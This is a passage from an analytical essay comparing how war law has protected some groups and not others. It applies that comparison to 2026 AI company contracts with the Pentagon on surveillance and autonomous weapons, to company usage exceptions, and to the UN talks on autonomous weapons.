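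The risk of escalation is a stronger reason for banning tear gas in war. Soldiers who are attacked with gas cannot stop to test it, and may reply with something deadlier. A side that has started with tear gas may also find it easier to move on to lethal agents, as Italy did in Ethiopia. Riots don't carry these risks, because neither rioters nor police have lethal chemical weapons. This part of the law therefore permits gas against people who cannot retaliate in kind, which recalls the colonial pattern. The resemblance is limited, because a crowd does not face the escalation that the ban is meant to prevent, and police may use the gas on citizens and foreigners alike.

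The greater danger is that a government will describe combat as policing, as Britain did when it bombed villages in Iraq. A US executive order of 1975 still permits tear gas in some wartime situations, including the rescue of downed aircrew and attacks in which the enemy hides behind civilians. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes* concludes that these uses can amount to combat, in which case they would breach the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 Chechen militants took hostages in a Moscow theatre, and Russian forces ended the siege by pumping in an anaesthetic gas that killed more than a hundred of the hostages. In 2021 members of the convention decided that spraying such drugs is not legitimate law enforcement.

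### Whether wider wording changed conduct

Most of the evidence for these changes consists of votes, manuals and official statements. The Tadić judges said they relied on such evidence because armies keep observers away from the fighting and spread false information about it, so a court can rarely establish how troops behave. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for identifying custom, but relying on it means that a customary rule may be well established and still be widely violated.

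Nigeria's civil war illustrates the difference. In 1967 the government ordered its troops to respect the Geneva Conventions in the breakaway region of Biafra, and in 1968 a firing squad publicly executed two officers for murdering four civilians. The judges cited both facts. In the same war, the government's blockade contributed to a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The bullet ban has a much better record. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, found wide adherence among states and no proven violation. But the ban required little change from most armies, since they already used jacketed bullets. Coupland and Loye also note that some bullets outside the 1899 definition cause similar wounds. To address this, Switzerland proposed at the CCW conferences to limit the energy a bullet may deposit in the first centimetres of the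 body, but other states were not ready to negotiate. Although they had extended existing rules to more people without opposition, a stricter rule might have required them to replace their ammunition.

Universal wording has not stopped governments determined to break a ban. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly ran the world's largest germ weapons programme for years afterwards. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had brought it close to war with the United States. International inspectors later concluded that its air force had since dropped sarin and chlorine on opposition-held towns, killing 43 people in Douma in 2018. The people there, like the villagers of the Rif, could not retaliate with chemical weapons. They had the law on their side, as the villagers had not, but Russia used its veto in the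 UN Security Council to shield Syria.

The strongest evidence that a universal ban can change conduct is the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The end of the Cold War made this easier, and Syria shows that a state can hide some of its stock or turn to chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses. Even so, the treaty removed most of the means of attack, and inspectors could check this without waiting for a war, which they could not do under a rule that only forbids use.

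### How much decolonisation explains

Without the votes of new states, Article 1(4) would almost certainly not exist. Their influence elsewhere is harder to find. By Burra's count, nearly half the states at the 1949 conference were African, Asian or Latin American, yet the reference to colonial conflicts stayed out. Britain and the superpowers were the main sponsors of the biological weapons ban. The United States, which had opposed Article 1(4), proposed the CCW amendment. The Tadić judges attributed the change in the law of internal wars to the growing frequency and cruelty of civil wars, the involvement of outside states, and the spread of human rights after 1948.

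Decolonisation did more to extend protection, because newly independent countries could join treaties themselves. Even a treaty with a reciprocity clause then excluded fewer people. Pakistan, which inherited most of India's north-west frontier in 1947, could decide for itself which treaties to join.

Independence did not protect people from their new governments, many of which disliked outside rules on rebellion as much as the colonial powers had. The conference of 1974 to 1977 also drafted a second protocol, on internal wars. Pakistan, which had lost its eastern half to a secession in 1971, proposed a much shorter version, and the other delegations accepted it to reach agreement. The cuts removed a ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

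## AI contracts that protect Americans from surveillance

When Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated limits on military surveillance with the Pentagon in early 2026, both companies sought protection for Americans, or for people in America. They left everyone else to existing US law, which gives foreigners abroad very little protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, protects people of any nationality, as well as stateless people.

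### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Military users could already use Anthropic's Claude models through partner companies, under Anthropic's usage policy and a government addendum. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that these terms broadly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. As far as Anthropic knows, the Pentagon did not object at first.

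In September 2025 the Pentagon began to insist that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic offered to relax other restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence contracts. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

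The Pentagon publicly denied wanting to carry out the surveillance at issue. Its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, and officials objected to a company limiting military authority. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, is sceptical. He reasons in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that if the Pentagon wanted every lawful use and rejected this ban, it must think some domestic mass surveillance is lawful. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Pentagon was ready to compromise at the end of the talks but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If that is right, the two sides disagreed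 about a real use of AI as well as about whether a company could limit the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. A California judge blocked one version of the designation that month (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The judges are deciding whether the government could blacklist Anthropic, so their ruling is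 unlikely to settle what a ban on domestic surveillance covers.

### Whom the two companies' terms protect

Anthropic has not published its contract, so the exact wording of its ban is unknown. Amodei's statement rules out "mass domestic surveillance". The court brief uses similar phrases interchangeably with "mass surveillance of Americans", but the two differ in whom they cover. A ban on domestic surveillance would protect people inside the country, including a foreign tourist in Ohio, while a ban on surveillance of Americans would protect them even in Paris. As thezvi points out, domestic mass surveillance is not a standard term in American law, so lawyers could not simply look up its definition. Because the ban covers only mass surveillance, the military could still use Claude against a single suspect inside the country where the law allows it.

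The ban left out lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and Amodei wrote openly that Anthropic supports using AI for both. According to thezvi, the company offered late in the talks to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main US law on surveillance for intelligence purposes. In return, it asked not to be required to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans.

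OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from the contract. The February version allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It required any handling of private information for intelligence to comply with a list of US laws and orders, and banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Read literally, the ban permits monitoring under any constraint, however weak, and it does not mention public information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that the deal did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, which Anthropic considered the crucial point.

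Many users were angry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites early reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent. On 2 March OpenAI announced two more clauses. Under the first, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using commercial personal data. The next day Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on this language but not formally signed it.

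The March clauses explicitly cover only U.S. persons and nationals. A U.S. person is an American citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, according to a fact sheet from House Intelligence Committee Democrats. "Nationals" adds a small group of non-citizens, mostly people born in American Samoa. If the contract follows the usual legal definition, it protects American companies but not foreign tourists in the United States.

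### Loopholes for surveillance of Americans

These clauses may protect even U.S. persons less than their wording suggests. If an American agency targets a foreigner who writes to someone in Ohio, it calls the collection of the Ohioan's messages "incidental" because the Ohioan was not the target. EFF and Laperruque warn that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the clauses could leave all such collection outside the ban.

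To show how much data this could involve, Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of those users were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without setting out to track any of them.

The clause on purchased data could still be valuable. Government agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom thezvi quotes, thinks a ban on using such data for intelligence would go beyond current law, if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. He then plays an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around the ban.

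FISA defines surveillance as acquiring the contents of communications, so Carson's hypothetical lawyer would argue that searching data the government has already bought isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single question, such as who in Tulsa went to the mosque and booked a trip to New York, would be neither. Carson does not predict that the Pentagon will read the clause this way, but the argument about searches is close to the government's own position. Laperruque notes that the government has long maintained that searching collected messages for an American's name is not surveillance.

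OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the models without a new agreement. The NSA intercepts communications around the world, so this exclusion may protect foreigners more than any other published term does, although it does not mention them. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the exclusion somewhat reduced his worry about the contract's failure to rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries.

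The two sides could easily undo the exclusion by signing a new agreement. Laperruque also asks whether the NSA could have another part of the Pentagon run tasks for it, or gain access through a joint task force. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, at the time of the announcement. A member of OpenAI's board previously led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. These ties show how close a permitted user can be to the excluded agency, though not that the NSA has used the models.

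### The nationality line in US law

A lawful-use standard inherits its limits from the law, and US surveillance law protects people largely according to nationality and location.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant. A foreigner abroad with no strong connection to the United States therefore has no Fourth Amendment claim.

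Congress drew a similar line in 1978 when it passed FISA, which did not cover foreigners abroad, according to a report by the House Intelligence Committee (2023). For surveillance inside the United States, the government generally had to show a special court probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added rules for targets abroad that made protection depend mainly on nationality, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2023) explains.

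The best known of these rules, Section 702, lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad. Agencies may target these foreigners only to obtain foreign intelligence. The special court approves the general procedures each year, but not the individual targets, of whom there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

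Executive Order 12333, issued by President Reagan in 1981, governs much of the spying that FISA does not cover, including interception on foreign networks, and no court approves the targets. Laperruque names several programmes under the order that collected data on millions of people. In 2022, President Biden signed an order that added some safeguards for people of all nationalities. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, observes that Biden's order still stands but doubts how much it can achieve under the current administration.

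Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals stay in force until they expire. The court reportedly gave the latest approval in March, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that it lasts until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that supporters, including senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want Congress to restore the section before its new members take office. Congress had not decided by early December.

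If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications they want from American companies. A Kenyan with an American email account would gain a protection she lacked when OpenAI signed its contract, and "all lawful purposes" would cover less than before, even though the contract had not changed. Two Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, and that order could remove the protection.

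OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance laws as they exist today, so later changes to those laws could not loosen its limits. thezvi reports that almost everyone who has given a legal opinion on the published wording disagrees. If they are right, Congress or the president could change whom the contract protects without asking OpenAI.

### Six cases under the two wordings

Suppose the military buys location records from millions of phones around the world and asks a model to identify each owner and work out where they sleep and whom they meet. Six cases show where the two companies' terms would apply. The last column instead covers intercepting someone's messages for intelligence, because US law regulates that far more tightly than buying data.

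| Person | Does Anthropic's ban apply? | Do OpenAI's March clauses apply? | Does US law require an individual court order to intercept messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen in Ohio | Yes | Yes, if the surveillance is deliberate | Generally yes |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | Probably | Yes, if the surveillance is deliberate | Generally yes |
| Tourist in Ohio | Unclear | No | Generally yes |
| American in Paris | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear since June 2026 |
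| Kenyan in Nairobi | No | No | No |
| The same Kenyan writing to the citizen in Ohio | Not for her; unclear for him | Not for her; unclear for him | No, if she is the target |

Permanent residents are safest under OpenAI's clauses, because "U.S. persons" includes them by definition. Anthropic's ban clearly covers them if the deciding word is "domestic", but some readers would take "Americans" to mean only citizens.

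General law protects a foreign tourist in Ohio better than OpenAI's new clauses do. Section 702 has never allowed the government to target anyone it knows is in the United States, whatever their nationality, and a promise to obey the law includes that rule. But the clause on purchased data does not cover the tourist's phone records, because he is neither a U.S. person nor a national. The published contract wording is narrower than OpenAI's summary of its red line as "mass domestic surveillance", which would naturally include him.

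It is unclear whether OpenAI's March clauses protect the American in Paris. The first bans "domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons, and surveillance of someone in France may not count as domestic. The second bans tracking U.S. persons without mentioning a place, but it only explains the first. Legal protection has also become less certain. Sections 703 and 704 of FISA, which generally required a court order to target U.S. persons abroad, expired with Section 702 in June. Executive Order 12333 still calls for a finding of probable cause before agencies use such surveillance on an American overseas, but the Attorney General makes that finding, not a judge.

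Neither company's ban applies to the Kenyan in Nairobi. OpenAI's February wording gives her a little protection because it refers to Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose" for handling private information. Analysts could not lawfully profile her out of curiosity, but they might easily define a purpose broad enough to include her, such as mapping support for an armed group in East Africa. She would then depend on the exclusion of the NSA and on whatever checks OpenAI runs.

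When she writes to the citizen in Ohio, his protection weakens. If she is a Section 702 target, the agencies collect both sides of the conversation, and the FBI can later search the database for his name. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. OpenAI's clauses would stop an analyst from using a model for a similar search only if the search counts as "deliberate" monitoring and not just a look at data the government already holds.

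He may soon be better protected. In February 2025 a federal court became the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant for such searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. An appeal is pending, and civil liberties groups want Congress to include a similar rule in any renewal of Section 702. But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that the rule these groups want would still allow searches for her name without a warrant. She could protect the content of her messages with end-to-end encryption, because an American provider cannot hand over text it cannot read. But encryption would not hide her phone's location from a data broker.

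### The contract papers released in September 2026

The wording matters less if nobody can detect a breach. OpenAI says it has technical control because its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own filters, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. Anthropic told the court that once the military deploys Claude through a partner's platform, the company cannot see how people use it or enforce its policy. thezvi says, however, that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The two may be describing different stages or systems, but by Anthropic's account, its ban depended largely on the military's good faith.

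In September The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes heavily redacted papers from the July 2025 deals with all four companies, and later amendments. They show closer cooperation than the official announcements suggested, including a provision in every contract for two-way information sharing.

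*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract called P00003 calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The evidence on whether the document was a draft is mixed. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. In a separate document dated 6 February, both sides agreed to an expanded version of P00003, but this does not prove that the version they agreed to included the phrase.

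If the phrase was in the final contract, it could weaken protection for everyone. A model trained to refuse the Pentagon as rarely as possible would be less likely to turn down a request to profile people, whether in Ohio or Nairobi. The dispute shows that the Pentagon at least wanted such a model.

Much less is public about Google's and xAI's contracts. The papers include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would sign only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". If the Pentagon kept to that condition, Google's and xAI's classified contracts contain the same inherited limit as OpenAI's, perhaps without the additional clauses protecting Americans.

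SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified networks with a wider group of companies, including Nvidia and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. According to the website Live in the Future, a source told the Associated Press that one unnamed company had secured wording on constitutional rights and civil liberties. One cannot tell whom that clause protects without knowing the company and the exact wording. A clause that referred only to constitutional rights would leave out most foreigners abroad.

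### The argument for a domestic limit

A government can tax, arrest and imprison the people who live under it, and it can use what it knows about them to stay in power. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing for himself, bases his argument on these powers in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory). Authoritarian governments used to need huge numbers of obedient people. In East Germany, 1 per cent of the population informed for the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. AI could do this work without leaking or disobeying an illegal order.

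Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each AI agent would be told to audit one person and might have no way to know that the choice was political. A human official, who goes home and reads the news, might realize that it was. Barak concludes that preventing domestic surveillance by governments is even more crucial than preventing privacy violations by foreign governments or companies, though he considers both important.

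The argument is strong, and it matters to foreigners too. People who are afraid to organise cannot easily vote out a government, and an American government that no longer feared losing elections would have one less reason to restrain itself abroad.

But Barak's reasoning fits the boundary in OpenAI's contract poorly. Many people who live under the American government's power are not U.S. persons, including foreign students, asylum seekers and immigrants without legal status. The government can detain and deport them, so surveillance is dangerous for them. The March clauses leave them out but protect American companies, which can't be imprisoned. A ban on mass surveillance of anyone in the United States would follow from Barak's reasoning much better, and Anthropic's phrase "mass domestic surveillance" may mean that.

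Amodei also appeals to democratic values, but he adds that AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. This argument applies equally to someone in Nairobi, whom a safeguard for Americans does not protect. The signatories of 1868 similarly argued that no wounded man should suffer uselessly, but promised restraint only towards one another.

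### The argument against it

Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues that the dispute in Washington should worry the rest of the world because neither company objected to mass surveillance as such. She appeals to privacy as a human right, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights grant to everyone. The covenant is another universally worded rule that the United States reads narrowly. The United States ratified it in 1992 but has long held that it does not apply to American conduct abroad.

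Surveillance by a foreign state can also lead to coercion. Irion cites the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who cannot vote in Israeli elections. A government can use what it learns about foreigners to deny them visas, freeze their money or choose whom to bomb. Barak mentions reports that the US military is already using AI to help select targets in Iran. So the American government rarely has everyday power over a Kenyan, but it can seriously harm her, and she cannot vote against it.

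The test for a justified limit therefore requires the companies to have a separate reason for leaving foreigners out. The best available reason is that a government has fewer ways to learn about danger abroad. It cannot send police to question witnesses in another country, and it expects other states to spy on its people. The US government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This is a good reason for a company to support foreign intelligence.

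The need for foreign intelligence does not justify excluding all foreigners from Anthropic's ban, because the ban concerns only mass surveillance. Reading the messages of a suspected arms dealer in Nairobi differs from profiling everyone in the city. Anthropic could have objected to the profiling and still allowed the targeted spying, and Amodei's statement gives no reason for treating the two alike. An agency might argue that it has to search a large collection of data to find suspects it does not yet know about, but it could make the same argument about surveillance within the United States, where Anthropic did not accept it.

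The companies may also have asked for what they thought they could get. A ban that protected everyone would have been harder to win than one limited to Americans, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over the narrower demand. That is a reason to begin with Americans, though neither company presented its terms as a first step. The clauses also did not make the Kenyan's position worse, since existing law already exposed her to surveillance.

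The retaliation model explains the outcome better than any belief that foreigners are inferior. Customers and voters could retaliate against OpenAI and the Pentagon, and most of the public anger was about surveillance of Americans. OpenAI announced more protection for Americans within three days of publishing the deal. Irion's objection on behalf of non-Americans appeared nine days after that announcement, and OpenAI's published terms contain no clause addressing it.

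## How adversary status changes what AI may be used for

The surveillance terms of early 2026 separated Americans from everyone else. AI companies also distinguish friendly foreigners from adversaries. A friendly government can get permission for work that a company's public rules forbid, while a firm with Chinese owners may be unable to open an account. These decisions mostly concern who may use a model, but they can also affect other people's safety.

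### Exceptions for approved governments

Anthropic tailors its usage policy for a government customer only if the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to reduce the harms that the public policy addresses. The clause appears in *Anthropic Usage Policy* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It does not name the governments that qualify, and ConductAtlas points out that there is no mechanism for telling the public which exceptions the company has granted.

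In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described an early set of exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as uncovering human trafficking, covert influence campaigns or sabotage. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking stayed in place.

By early 2026 Anthropic listed operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*. In September 2025 the company had added a section to its published policy that bans breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure. "Cyber operations" can mean defending a network, so the list does not prove that Anthropic lifted the hacking ban for the Pentagon, and outsiders cannot check because the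 contract is secret.

Some government customers also get a different model. Anthropic told Gizmodo, for the article *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, that it built Claude Gov specifically for intelligence agencies. When it launched these models in June 2025, it advertised that they refuse less often when handling classified material. So the company had changed the model's trained behaviour for these customers as well as its contract terms.

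OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy forbids anyone to develop or use weapons with its services, and requires the company's "review and approval" for national security and intelligence work. The version in force a month earlier restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Gizmodo noted may not rule out legal monitoring. Google's policy lets the company make exceptions where it thinks substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. In February 2025, Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

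Meta's rules on military use of its Llama models favoured the United States and selected partners. Anyone could download the models, but the licence banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors, and for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States. In September 2025 it extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Armies of other countries, such as Kenya, would still have needed separate permission.

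The ban did little to restrain adversaries. Days before Meta announced the first exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

Giving a government more latitude than a private customer is not suspicious in itself. Police officers may carry weapons that shopkeepers may not, and somebody has to analyse signs of a coming attack. But the people who bear the risk are often outside the country whose law grants the permission. Anthropic's exception for "legally authorized" foreign intelligence, for example, inherits the limits of American surveillance law.

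### Bans on users by country and ownership

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their models, and all three leave out mainland China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an unsupported region. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a games studio in Singapore with a majority owner in Shenzhen lost access.

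This rule does not depend on citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in London can open an account, but an American living in Shenzhen cannot. In that respect it is less crude than the US government's order of June 2026, which shut out foreign nationals even if they lived in America.

Anthropic gave security reasons for the ban. A company under Chinese control may have to hand over data or help the intelligence services, even if its offices are elsewhere. It could also use Claude to build tools for a hostile military, or train a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic seems sincere about these reasons, because Amodei wrote that it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

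The reasons for exclusion fit some firms much better than others. A games studio is unlikely to help an army, though Anthropic would find it hard to tell a harmless subsidiary from a front company. In any case, the studio loses only a product and can use a Chinese model instead. The ownership rule does not permit Anthropic's remaining customers to use Claude against the studio's staff, so the rule is a poor match for the colonial exemption.

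### Early access for selected defenders

Releasing models that are very good at finding security flaws raises a harder problem, because people without access may be less safe. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It instead gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

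Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them in its announcement, so a full count by country is impossible.

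The security case for limiting access is that a model that helps an engineer find and repair a flaw can also help a criminal find and exploit it. If defenders get the model some months earlier, they can make repairs before attackers have anything as good. Every extra user makes a leak more likely, so the group has to be small, and it makes sense to start with the companies whose software the most people use.

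On that reasoning, the American list protects many people who are not American. A bank in Lagos that runs Windows and Linux gets the repairs too, provided it installs them. But it may also depend on payment software from a small local supplier, which the partners had little reason to check. Publishing a repair can also put organisations that are slow to update in more danger for a while, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong.

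JPMorganChase is the hardest choice to defend on these grounds. Microsoft's repairs reach customers everywhere, but a bank mainly protects its own systems and account holders. Its size and skilled security staff are reasons to include it, but they do not explain why a large bank in São Paulo or Frankfurt should wait. Anthropic probably chose participants for usefulness and trust, not nationality, but a company tends to trust firms it already works with, and most of those are near home. Access may therefore be limited in practice, and a published list of all the participants would help settle whether it is.

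Governments can also influence whose systems are repaired first. The US government gained some of this influence in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Company terms on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. AI Spectrum India reports that Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons but supports partly autonomous ones. Amodei's main reason was that today's models are not reliable enough. He added that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical for national defence, so the refusal may be temporary.

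Anthropic's refusal applies whoever the victim is, whether a Russian conscript or a villager in Yemen. Amodei explained it by writing that the company would not knowingly supply a product that puts "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The phrase could mean American civilians only, although the civilians closest to an unreliable weapon would usually be foreign. Anthropic's promise is therefore, if anything, wider than its stated reason, whereas the promise in the 1868 declaration was narrower than the reason given for it.

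OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from letting the models independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The limit therefore depends on those rules. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, and the contract cites the version dated 25 January 2023.

That directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision, do not need this review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive it in cases of urgent military need.

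The directive calls for human "judgment" rather than "control", and American diplomats have also preferred "judgment" at the UN talks. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that department policy never "requires human control" and that this part of OpenAI's clause forbids very little. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking OpenAI. These weaknesses affect everyone in a weapon's path equally, since neither the clause nor the directive mentions nationality. But the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not bind border guards or police.

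### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed these weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. Its members extended its older protocols to internal wars in 2001. The convention now has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. A group of government experts met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by an operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) why this description may be very broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station whose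 data is useful but not essential to a missile battery. The new wording might include any sensor or computer that could pass a target to a weapon. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed. On either reading, the target's nationality is irrelevant.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft that the September report replaced, is more limited in the situations it covers. It affirmed that the law of war governs these weapons in both international and internal conflicts. It had no reciprocity clause and prohibited inherently indiscriminate systems "in all circumstances", so it would have protected rebels and the people living around them. But it did not mention policing or borders, and its opening words, still in brackets, tied it to the scope of the CCW, which excludes riots and isolated acts of violence.

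The September text appears to be no wider. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to a preparatory meeting and described its requirement of human judgment as a way to ensure compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". The December draft had referred to international law in general, with the law of war as the most important part.

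If a state puts an autonomous gun on its border and the gun kills migrants in peacetime, human rights law would apply, but rules that cover only armed conflict probably would not. A government could also try to avoid those rules by describing a campaign against rebels as police work. The 1933 draft treaty needed an explicit exception to permit police bombing, but rules limited to armed conflict leave police use outside their scope without an exception.

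Just before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye's delegate said that any "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She gave the example of states that, like Türkiye, have not joined the First Additional Protocol, which obliges its members to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. On Türkiye's reading, a person's protection would depend partly on which treaties the attacker had joined.

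The ICRC has recommended a rule that leaves less room for such differences. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. The rule would protect enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

### The November 2026 review conference

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the year. At the start of one session, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted about 40 states in favour of negotiating from the December draft. By the end of the session it counted more than 70, after a group of African states joined the call. By November, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and last-minute changes in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer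 Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) agreed that the report understated the group's progress but said it was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The review conference in Geneva did not start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and that Russia considered existing law adequate. Russia had told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide for itself how to control them.

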